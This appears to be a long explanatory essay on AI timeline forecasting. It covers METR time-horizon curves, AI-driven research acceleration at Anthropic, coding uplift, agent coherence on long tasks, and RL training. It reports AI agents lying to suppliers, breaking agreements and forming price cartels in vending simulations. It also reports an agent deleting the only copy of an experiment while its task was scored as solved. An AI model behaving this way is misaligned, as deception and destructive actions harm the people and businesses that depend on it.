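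Under the formula, going from 15 nanoseconds to 20,000 hours takes 52 doublings instead of 16. This raises the wait from six years to almost 20 on the exponential curve. On the superexponential curve, the wait rises only from 37 months to just under 45, so a computer that can do nothing at all would be only eight months behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The comparison shows that the date this curve gives depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% shrinkage, and hardly at all on what models could do in March 2025. It doesn't prove the curve wrong over the range where the forecasters used it, which ended when the horizon reached the required length. Nobody would expect doubling times to start shrinking at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and many useful approximations give absurd results outside their range.

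The forecasters fixed the 10% without giving a range. At 5%, Lifland's ten-year horizon arrives after 51 months, and at 15% after 28. Lifland disagreed with the physicist on method but accepted several of his points. In his revision of May 2025 he let the percentage vary, and his median from the horizon model moved from 2027 to 2029. His median from the RE-Bench model moved from 2028 to 2030. His overall forecast had been 2030 from the start because he had added time for unknown mistakes in his models.

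There was at least one such mistake. Both models estimate how much AI speeds up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast at the end. The forecasters meant to interpolate between the extra speeds, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code interpolated between the whole factors instead, which gives 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged the error in December 2025 and estimated that it shifted the median date by about nine months. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

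### Reasons to expect shorter doublings

Lifland and Jurkovic's main reason is that, for people, the step from one month to two seems smaller than the step from one day to two. A working month is a little over four doublings longer than a working day, so under the 10% rule the later step should take about 63% as long as the earlier one.

The forecasters had no measurements behind that figure. The physicist doubted it even for people, since an amateur can often do a week's work by following tutorials, but a year's work needs someone with years of experience. He thought it even less likely for language models, because they learn from examples and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes is also mild evidence against the forecasters' claim, because it means the easy doublings came early. But the claim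 is mostly about tasks longer than any in that data.

Another argument for superexponential growth needs no assumption about human skills. If an AI is at least as good as skilled people on tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever to exist, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish when that would happen. Horizons could double at a constant pace until they reach several years and only then grow faster. Anyone who requires a horizon of a month and a half, as Jurkovic did, needs to know how horizons grow well before they reach several years.

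The forecasters also pointed out that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. According to rumour, GPT-4 came out seven months after its pretraining ended, whereas xAI's Grok 3 came out after only one. They took this as a sign of faster growth, but it implies slower growth. If two models come out 24 months apart, the first after a seven-month delay and the second after a one-month delay, their developers finished them 30 months apart. Four doublings would then average 7.5 months each, rather than the six months suggested by the release dates. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

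The remaining evidence is that time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. This evidence was thin in April 2025. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first hint of faster growth rested on only six data points. There is now considerably more data.

### Testing the curves

Even with perfect measurements, the two curves would be hard to tell apart at first. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, the exponential curve reaches 1.6 hours after 12 months, and the superexponential curve reaches 1.9 hours. After 20 months they reach 5.4 and 12 hours. After 30 months, in September 2027, they reach 25 and 344 hours, and it should be obvious by then which curve fits better.

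The next table compares the curves with METR's 80% horizons, all in minutes. GPT-5's value comes from the original suite and the others from Time Horizon 1.1, so the column mixes two scales.

| Model | Months after March 2025 | Exponential | Superexponential | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 32 | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 82 | 95 | 70 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 | 111 | 141 | about 240 |

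Three models fell below both curves, so in February 2026 both forecasts looked too fast. Two months later they looked too slow, because Claude Mythos Preview came out well above both curves, though its value is the least reliable in the table. The measurements scatter around the curves by much more than the curves differ, so they don't favour either one.

METR's November 2026 update doesn't settle which curve is right either. The leading models had reached a 50% horizon of about one working week. For the models in the table, the 80% horizon was between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the leading models' 80% horizon was roughly four to ten hours. The two curves give 5.4 and 12 hours at 20 months, but the models on METR's chart came out somewhat earlier, when both curves were lower.

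The doubling time is a better test. On the superexponential curve, it would have fallen from 4.5 months in March 2025 to 2.5 months in November 2026. But METR measured 3.5 months in March 2025, for models since 2024, and about 3.6 months in November 2026, for recent models. Both figures are averages over many months, so they would reflect only part of a recent fall. Still, if the doubling time had been falling all along, the later figure should be clearly lower.

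A single drop in the doubling time is a simpler description and fits at least as well. The doubling time was about seven months until 2024, then fell to about three and a half, perhaps because of reinforcement learning, and has stayed there. A single drop makes forecasts earlier but gives no reason to expect another. Even if the faster pace proved temporary, its effect would last, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave time horizons about ten times as long. METR's January estimate of the doubling time was 89 days, which shows how much the estimate varies with the choice of tasks and models. If the doubling time were shrinking by less than 10% with each doubling, that variation could easily obscure the trend.

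### Acceleration caused by AI

Horizon growth can speed up for two reasons. Longer tasks may need fewer new skills, so the same improvement in a model produces a larger increase in horizon. Or AI may speed up AI research, so models improve faster. Lifland and Jurkovic's 45% and 40% cover only the first reason, and the effect of AI on research is additional. Researchers should be able to tell the two apart by looking at other measures of capability, which would also accelerate if AI sped up research but not if longer tasks merely needed fewer new skills.

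The best evidence of faster research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks ending in late October, METR examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, computing budgets, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

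METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate also depends on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. The newsletter thezvi concedes that the results for public models alone could be read as one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace.

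METR's horizon chart does not show capability growth doubling in speed. If capability grew twice as fast and horizons rose with it as before, the horizon's doubling time should have fallen from about four months to about two, but it fell only to 3.6. The chart covers several companies, though, and Anthropic's strongest models were unreleased. Either the speed-up is mostly inside Anthropic so far, or the capability index and the horizon no longer rise together as they did.

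Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. METR could disclose only that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also disagreed internally about the estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had a commercial interest in how the findings looked because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts model access from the companies it evaluates.

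### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, although it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most of the reasoning for the 80% isn't public, but Rodriguez gives part of it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. Hiring many people, finding new data or making one big discovery could have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted.

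If AI is the cause, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on this study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If total growth doubles while training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to contribute three times as much growth as before if they contributed half of the old growth, or two and a half times as much if they contributed two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the total.

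Better algorithms require both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of research labour. Finding improvements two to three times as fast with the same computing power therefore requires labour to be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. She notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar figure. In informal polls and interviews, users of the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

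This agreement is weaker than it looks because Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments would have stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would not have, because faster researchers have more ideas to test, which gives a company good reason to buy more computing power. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since compute for experiments is a different quantity. In a model that Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

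Cotra's estimate also shrinks if experiments grow in step with labour. Labour then needs to become only two or three times as productive, before allowing for easy discoveries running out, and the 12-fold self-reports look inflated. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports similar doubts from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They pointed to the thin public evidence and to Anthropic's spending on computing power, which is growing faster than its models' capabilities.

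The disagreement matters more for forecasts than the exact share does. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. If Tadepalli is right, each further speed-up requires a matching increase in computing power for experiments, so money and chips would limit the process even if the AI kept getting better at research. His argument about the incentive seems strong, but settling the question would require knowing how much Anthropic spends on experiments, and outsiders don't.

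### From horizons to coding uplift

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced the AI 2027 models with the AI Futures Model, which predicts how effective compute grows and how much of it an automated coder needs. At first they derived that requirement from METR's horizons. By August 2026, AI Futures Project had found this unsatisfactory, partly because people disagreed strongly about how superexponentially the horizon grows with effective compute. Reasonable assumptions about this gave very different dates, as the 37 and 73 months did in the earlier model.

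The project also corrected its model, which had counted AI's help twice. It had treated the present pace of progress as the pace people would achieve alone. If AI already contributes, effective compute has been growing faster than that, and each increase has lengthened the time horizon by less than the model implied. Projecting the faster growth forward with the old estimate of how much each increase adds to the horizon gives dates that are too early.

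The project now prefers a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus one. In the simple version, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

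Uplift has a clearer end point than a horizon, and the forecasters expect it to stay closer to exponential, but it is much harder to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months in deference to colleagues. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the automated coder would arrive around November 2027.

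Other data suggest slower growth. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The part above 1 therefore doubled about every seven months, a rate that would move Kokotajlo's date to early 2029. The value of work is not the same as coding speed, for which the median estimate was higher, at 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew from earlier research that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

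Experiments would be better than surveys, but they have become difficult to run. When METR (2026) tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, one developer admitted to leaving out tasks that AI finishes in two hours but would take him 20, because he did not want to risk having to do them by hand. The measured speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times is therefore probably too low. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. With that starting value, the period he calculates would last 44 months instead of 21 and end in the spring of 2030.

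Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025, so his estimate is too high if AI writes longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

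The project also added revenue as an anchor. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the automated coder milestone. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, and it is less informative about coding than uplift or horizons are.

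The project's dates from all three anchors combined were slightly earlier in August 2026 than in April. Kokotajlo adopted the model's result almost unchanged, moving it forward by one month. He also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario, and his best estimate was that they were moving at 75% of its pace, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Lifland again added time for unknown errors, though less than in 2025, and for possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

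METR's study appeared three months after this forecast, and Cotra thinks it points to much earlier dates than the project's. METR's figure for how much AI speeds up progress was well above what informed outsiders had assumed. Greenblatt, whose estimates the project had used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

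## Why agents fail on long tasks

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and forecasts of whether they will be able to work for weeks depend on why. Longer tasks might be harder only because they contain more steps at which an agent can make a mistake. In that case, better accuracy at each step would soon make month-long work possible. But agents might also lack a separate ability to keep their work coherent over a long task, which better accuracy at each step would not give them.

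### What coherence means

Researchers call that separate ability coherence. An agent is coherent if each action still serves the original goal and fits with what it has already done and learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, speculated that language models could not do most remote work because they lacked coherence, and Backlund and Petersson (2025) later built a test for it in *Vending-Bench*.

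Coherence is easy to confuse with single-step skill, reliability and memory. A bookkeeper has the skill if she can post any one invoice correctly, reliability if she would get the same month's books right every time she did them, and memory if she can look up the deposit the landlord refunded in week one. She is coherent if a wrong balance in week four makes her think of that refund, check it and correct the entry that caused the problem. An agent can have memory without coherence if the refund is in its notes but it never consults them. It can also be coherent but unreliable if it follows a sensible plan every time but misreads a figure in one attempt out of three.

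### Independent errors

In the simplest model of failure, coherence plays no part. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent of each other, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. The number of steps an agent completes at a success rate s is:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
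|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a benchmark score, but lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Task length doubles whenever the error rate halves, so it could keep growing exponentially even if each gain in accuracy were half the size of the last.

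The formula gives no reason to expect that developers can keep halving the error rate at a steady pace. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue that models which write one word after another are "doomed", because any constant error rate eventually ruins a long enough task. Both conclusions follow from the same equation and differ only in their assumptions about how low the error rate can go. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. It reports that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which.

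### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human work instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with its 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day would have a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

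The model predicts every other horizon from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long, and the 99% horizon is about 0.014 times as long. The leading models have a 50% horizon of about one working week, so their 80% horizon would be about 13 hours and their 99% horizon about 35 minutes. The 99% horizon would have to double about six times to reach a working week, which would take three and a half years at METR's original doubling time of seven months and just under two years at the latest one of 3.6 months.

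Measured pairs of horizons, all from METR's original task suite, don't fit this prediction well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

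Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to reconcile. Even if its true 50% horizon were 1 hour 49 minutes, the bottom of METR's interval, its 80% horizon would be only 0.25 times as long. The mismatch also extends to other models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for its fitted curves, which implies a typical 80% horizon of a fifth of the 50% horizon.

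### Differences between tasks

The most natural explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Every task has a constant hazard, but the agent's 50% horizon is 111 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The hard tasks bring its success rate below 80% early, and the easy ones slow its decline after that. On four-hour tasks the agent would still succeed 42% of the time, compared with 22% if every task had a half-life of 111 minutes.

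This changes what an employer should conclude from a low 80% horizon. Under the half-life model, the agent is unreliable on all work, and a manager can't know in advance which job will fail. If the tasks differ, a manager can learn which kinds of work the agent does dependably and which it almost always fails. Nguyen and Fithian found that a high share of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, which suggests that the tasks do differ.

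Researchers disagree about how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that the 80% horizon of a leading model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, was about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only five or six minutes on tasks picked at random. People working with METR replied that its figure on the newer suite was 42 minutes, and that its method already reflects the spread in difficulty because it fits the curve to all tasks. One of them suspected that Moss had mistaken inaccurate estimates of how long tasks take people for real differences in difficulty.

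In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard after a re-analysis with a Weibull curve, a standard extension of his model. The curve has a shape parameter k, which is 1 if the hazard is constant and lower if the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents, with little change from older to newer models, and 0.37 for people. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than a fifth of the 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so with a constant hazard they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks.

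A falling hazard would help agents on long tasks, because an agent that got through the first day would be likely to get through the second. But a curve of success against task length can't show that the hazard falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, tasks with constant, falling or rising hazards can all produce METR's curve if the mix of easy and hard tasks is right. The human figures have the same weakness, because they combine people of different ability.

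Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the hazard is constant. If it is constant across tasks, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, two successes at a one-hour task were typically as likely as one success at a 79-minute task. Agents therefore repeated their successes more often than they would under a constant hazard, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. On the newer suite, this finding disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The original result might also mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, rather than that agents get worse as they go. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

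The predicted success rate on month-long tasks depends heavily on the choice of curve. If an agent's 50% horizon is one working week, its chance of completing a task that takes a working month is 6% under the half-life model, 20% under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, and 23% under METR's curve with its average slope. Nobody has tested any of the three at that length. The curves also differ on short tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of that of METR's curve, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

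### Errors that lead to more errors

Real errors are not independent. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts, while an agent whose mistakes make further mistakes more likely can complete only shorter ones.

Sinha and colleagues studied the second effect with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. The team tested seven open models of different sizes and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

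To find out why accuracy fell, the team edited the models' earlier answers to contain a set proportion of errors. When the history had no errors, accuracy still fell by turn 100, but it fell less in larger models, and very large ones stayed almost perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further, and using a larger model did not help. The team calls this effect of past errors self-conditioning. A likely cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue the text it is given, and the most likely continuation of text full of mistakes is another mistake.

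Models trained with RL to reason before they answer did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. RL may have weakened their tendency to continue the text they are given. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons from scratch each turn. Telling models to check their previous answers helped much less, because they also made mistakes while checking and used up the space they had for text.

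Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could do no more than six. With it, at 80% accuracy or better, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, Claude 4 Sonnet would have made an error about once in 1,900 steps and GPT-5 about once in 10,000, a difference that would not have shown up on a single-step test.

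Keeping a running total is necessary for long work but far from sufficient, as Sinha and colleagues say themselves. Extra text can also disrupt the total. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) inserted blocks of it while models kept a counter, and this damaged the counter far more than the work within each step. In real projects, mistakes also end up in files, where they remain even if the agent reasons afresh. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong ID in an early table distorts everything built on it, while the agent makes local fixes instead of rechecking its assumptions.

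### Recovery depends on feedback

Both effects were common in the largest study of such mistakes, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It examined 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models, covering terminal tasks, software repairs and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents still solved the task after that mistake in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed that anything had gone wrong.

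In the two areas where annotators had labelled every step, an agent got 3.0% and 5.3% of steps wrong after a correct step, and 40.4% and 58.1% wrong after an incorrect one. If errors were independent, the lower rates would give an agent an even chance of completing 23 steps in one area and 13 in the other without a mistake. These runs averaged around 30 steps, so how often an agent recovers matters at least as much as how often it makes a first mistake. Hard tasks produce many mistakes anyway, so this clustering doesn't prove that one error causes another. The errors that Sinha and colleagues planted are better evidence of causation, though they come from a much simpler task.

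Whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended on the task and the feedback it got, not on the software around the model. In software repairs, agents often missed their mistakes but recovered because the environment's responses exposed the errors. In terminal tasks, they more often noticed the mistake but stayed stuck. In bookkeeping, the bank's records expose a payment entered twice, but a bad estimate of an expense that hasn't been billed has no such check and can distort the books for months. The balances in Penrose Labs' year-long test drifted in much the same way.

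Planning several steps ahead may help agents when feedback is missing. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that, in fully predictable test environments, agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong turn, while agents that worked out the consequences of several steps recovered from errors at any point. Few jobs are that predictable. Rahman and colleagues took a different approach, training a small model to find mistakes and using it to choose the best of several attempts, which raised success on terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method suits work that can be attempted repeatedly, such as a coding task, but not running a business for a month, because a company can't repeat the same month and keep the best result.

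Some mistakes also can't be undone. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large folder that held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The scoring program still counted the task as solved. The damage has no consequences on a short benchmark task, but an agent still responsible for that experiment the following week would have failed at its job.

### A year of running a vending machine

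Vending-Bench, developed by the company Andon Labs, tests whether agents can stay coherent for much longer. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for profit, which involves finding suppliers, negotiating by email, ordering stock and setting prices. Each task is simple, but Backlund and Petersson found in 2025 that performance often deteriorated over long runs.

A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of fees, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that scores are averaged over five runs.

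The leading models of 2026 can run a simulated vending machine for a year and make money. That summer, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines on the same simulated San Francisco street and let them email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

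This is evidence against the view that agents inevitably become incoherent after a few hundred steps. But a bank balance is a poor measure of coherence because it also depends on bargaining skill and willingness to deceive. Breaking 11 agreements can be a coherent way to pursue profit, and an agent that kept its word might earn less without being less coherent. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that Claude Fable 5 did worse than expected and formed price cartels in most runs. The same model had the best score on APEX-Accounting's separate bookkeeping tasks, so doing well on single tasks may not be enough to run a business.

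*AutoVend* (2026) makes the related criticism that, in all such simulations, the final result alone shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. These simulations, which now include online shops and a supermarket, are also simpler than most jobs. The owner never changes the goal halfway through, and no colleague relies on the agent's work.

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic also had Claude run a real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude could find suppliers, answer customers and manage stock, but it lost money in the first phase because customers exploited its discounts and its mistakes compounded. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the second phase went better after the companies switched to a newer model, revised the instructions, and added more tools and roles. They made these changes together, so nobody knows which helped.

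### Notes and summaries

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In Vending-Bench 2, the window reportedly holds 69,000 tokens, or pieces of words, while the agent writes 60 to 100 million over the year. By the end, the window holds about a thousandth of what the agent has written. The software cuts old text automatically, so the agent must rely on notes and reminders it wrote for itself.

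Other systems ask the model to summarise its history when the window fills up. This saves space, but the model has to predict what will matter later. *The Horizon Gap* describes agents that lose safety rules in this way. A summary written for the current task can easily leave out a rule that hasn't come up yet, and the agent may then break that rule the first time it applies. The landlord's refund could be lost just as easily, because it looks unimportant until the balance is wrong.

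Larger context windows would reduce this problem, but more text isn't always better. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models kept an accurate total for longer when they could see only the last few turns, because fewer of their old mistakes remained in view. Removing the earlier turns worked because the latest total contained everything the next step needed. No single number can replace the records from a month of bookkeeping, so the agent has to judge which details to keep, such as the refund, and which to drop, such as its bad guesses.

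### Learning on the job

Even perfect notes might not make up for an agent's inability to learn on the job. A new bookkeeper is much better in her sixth month than in her first because she has learned which suppliers send late invoices and how the owner likes things done. Training an agent changes its model, but normal use doesn't, so an agent on its hundredth day at a company has the same model it had on its first. On this argument, such an agent can finish tasks but can't hold a job. Kokotajlo and Barnett have both raised versions of this concern.

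One reply is that agents can learn through text. If the bookkeeper's knowledge consists of facts and rules, an agent can write them down and reread them in seconds every morning, which no person could do. Every copy of the agent can use the same notes, whereas each new employee has to learn the job from scratch. The reply is strongest for facts, such as the refund, and weaker for skills that people can't put into words, such as sensing that an invoice looks wrong.

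Developers could also reduce how much a model has to learn at each company by training it on many similar ones beforehand, just as an experienced accountant settles into a new company faster than a beginner. This training would cover what the companies have in common, but not what is peculiar to one of them. Developers release new models every few months, but a new model has no information about a particular company's habits unless its notes or training data include it.

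Project Vend's results are consistent with either view of whether agents can hold a job. The shop improved, but people chose the new model, rewrote the instructions and added the tools, so they did at least part of the learning. Skeptics will point out that an employee would have noticed on her own that the discounts were losing money, while others will reply that managers retrain staff and change their tools all the time. To settle the question, Andon Labs would have to keep the model, instructions and tools fixed, let the agent carry over only its own notes, and compare its twelfth month with its first.

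## What more pretraining and reinforcement learning can add

Better training could fix some of the failures that stop agents on long tasks. An agent that misread fewer figures or caught more of its own mistakes would finish longer tasks, even if it never learned anything on the job. The third premise of the argument for short timelines is that more pretraining and RL will keep producing such gains.

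### What each kind of training contributes

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, and therefore most of its accuracy on a single step. For example, a model trained on accounting textbooks can record a refunded deposit. RL trains the model to choose tools, decide when to check a result and respond to failed attempts. The two overlap, since RL also improves accuracy and pretraining data includes many accounts of people fixing mistakes.

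How much RL achieves depends on the model it starts from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which models of ten sizes learned to solve puzzles after pretraining on budgets that differed by a factor of up to 1,000. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining did better and kept their lead after training on worked solutions, so they were stronger when RL began. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), small models learned to plan trips using tools. Going from three to seven billion parameters raised success by 15.8 percentage points under one way of scoring the plans. The paper concludes that the base model's capacity remains a primary bottleneck.

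*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found the same with more computation. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, overtook an eight-billion-parameter model after a sixth as much RL. A developer that stopped improving its pretrained models would therefore also gain less from RL.

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models new ways to solve problems or makes them use existing ones more often. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers before and after RL on mathematics, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy missing from the earlier 16. This doesn't prove that RL taught the model those strategies, because the model might have used them before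 RL if given more attempts.

The team therefore also let the models try each problem 1,024 times. On BoxNet, a task the model rarely solved before RL, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%. On a mathematics competition, RL raised the single-attempt success rate but lowered the share of problems solved at least once.

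For remote work, an agent's success rate on a single attempt matters more than whether it can succeed once in many attempts. If an agent checks its balances in one run out of 50 and RL makes it check them in every run, the agent becomes much more useful, even though it has learned no new skill.

### One training step

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to find the entry that makes a ledger wrong by $400. The developer needs an environment, here a copy of some accounting software with an invented company's records, and a grader, a program that checks the corrected ledger. One step of a common form of RL then works like this:

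1. The model attempts the task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. An attempt may include hundreds of requests to open files, run searches and change entries.
2. The grader gives each attempt a score of 1 if the ledger is right and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Many versions then divide by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.
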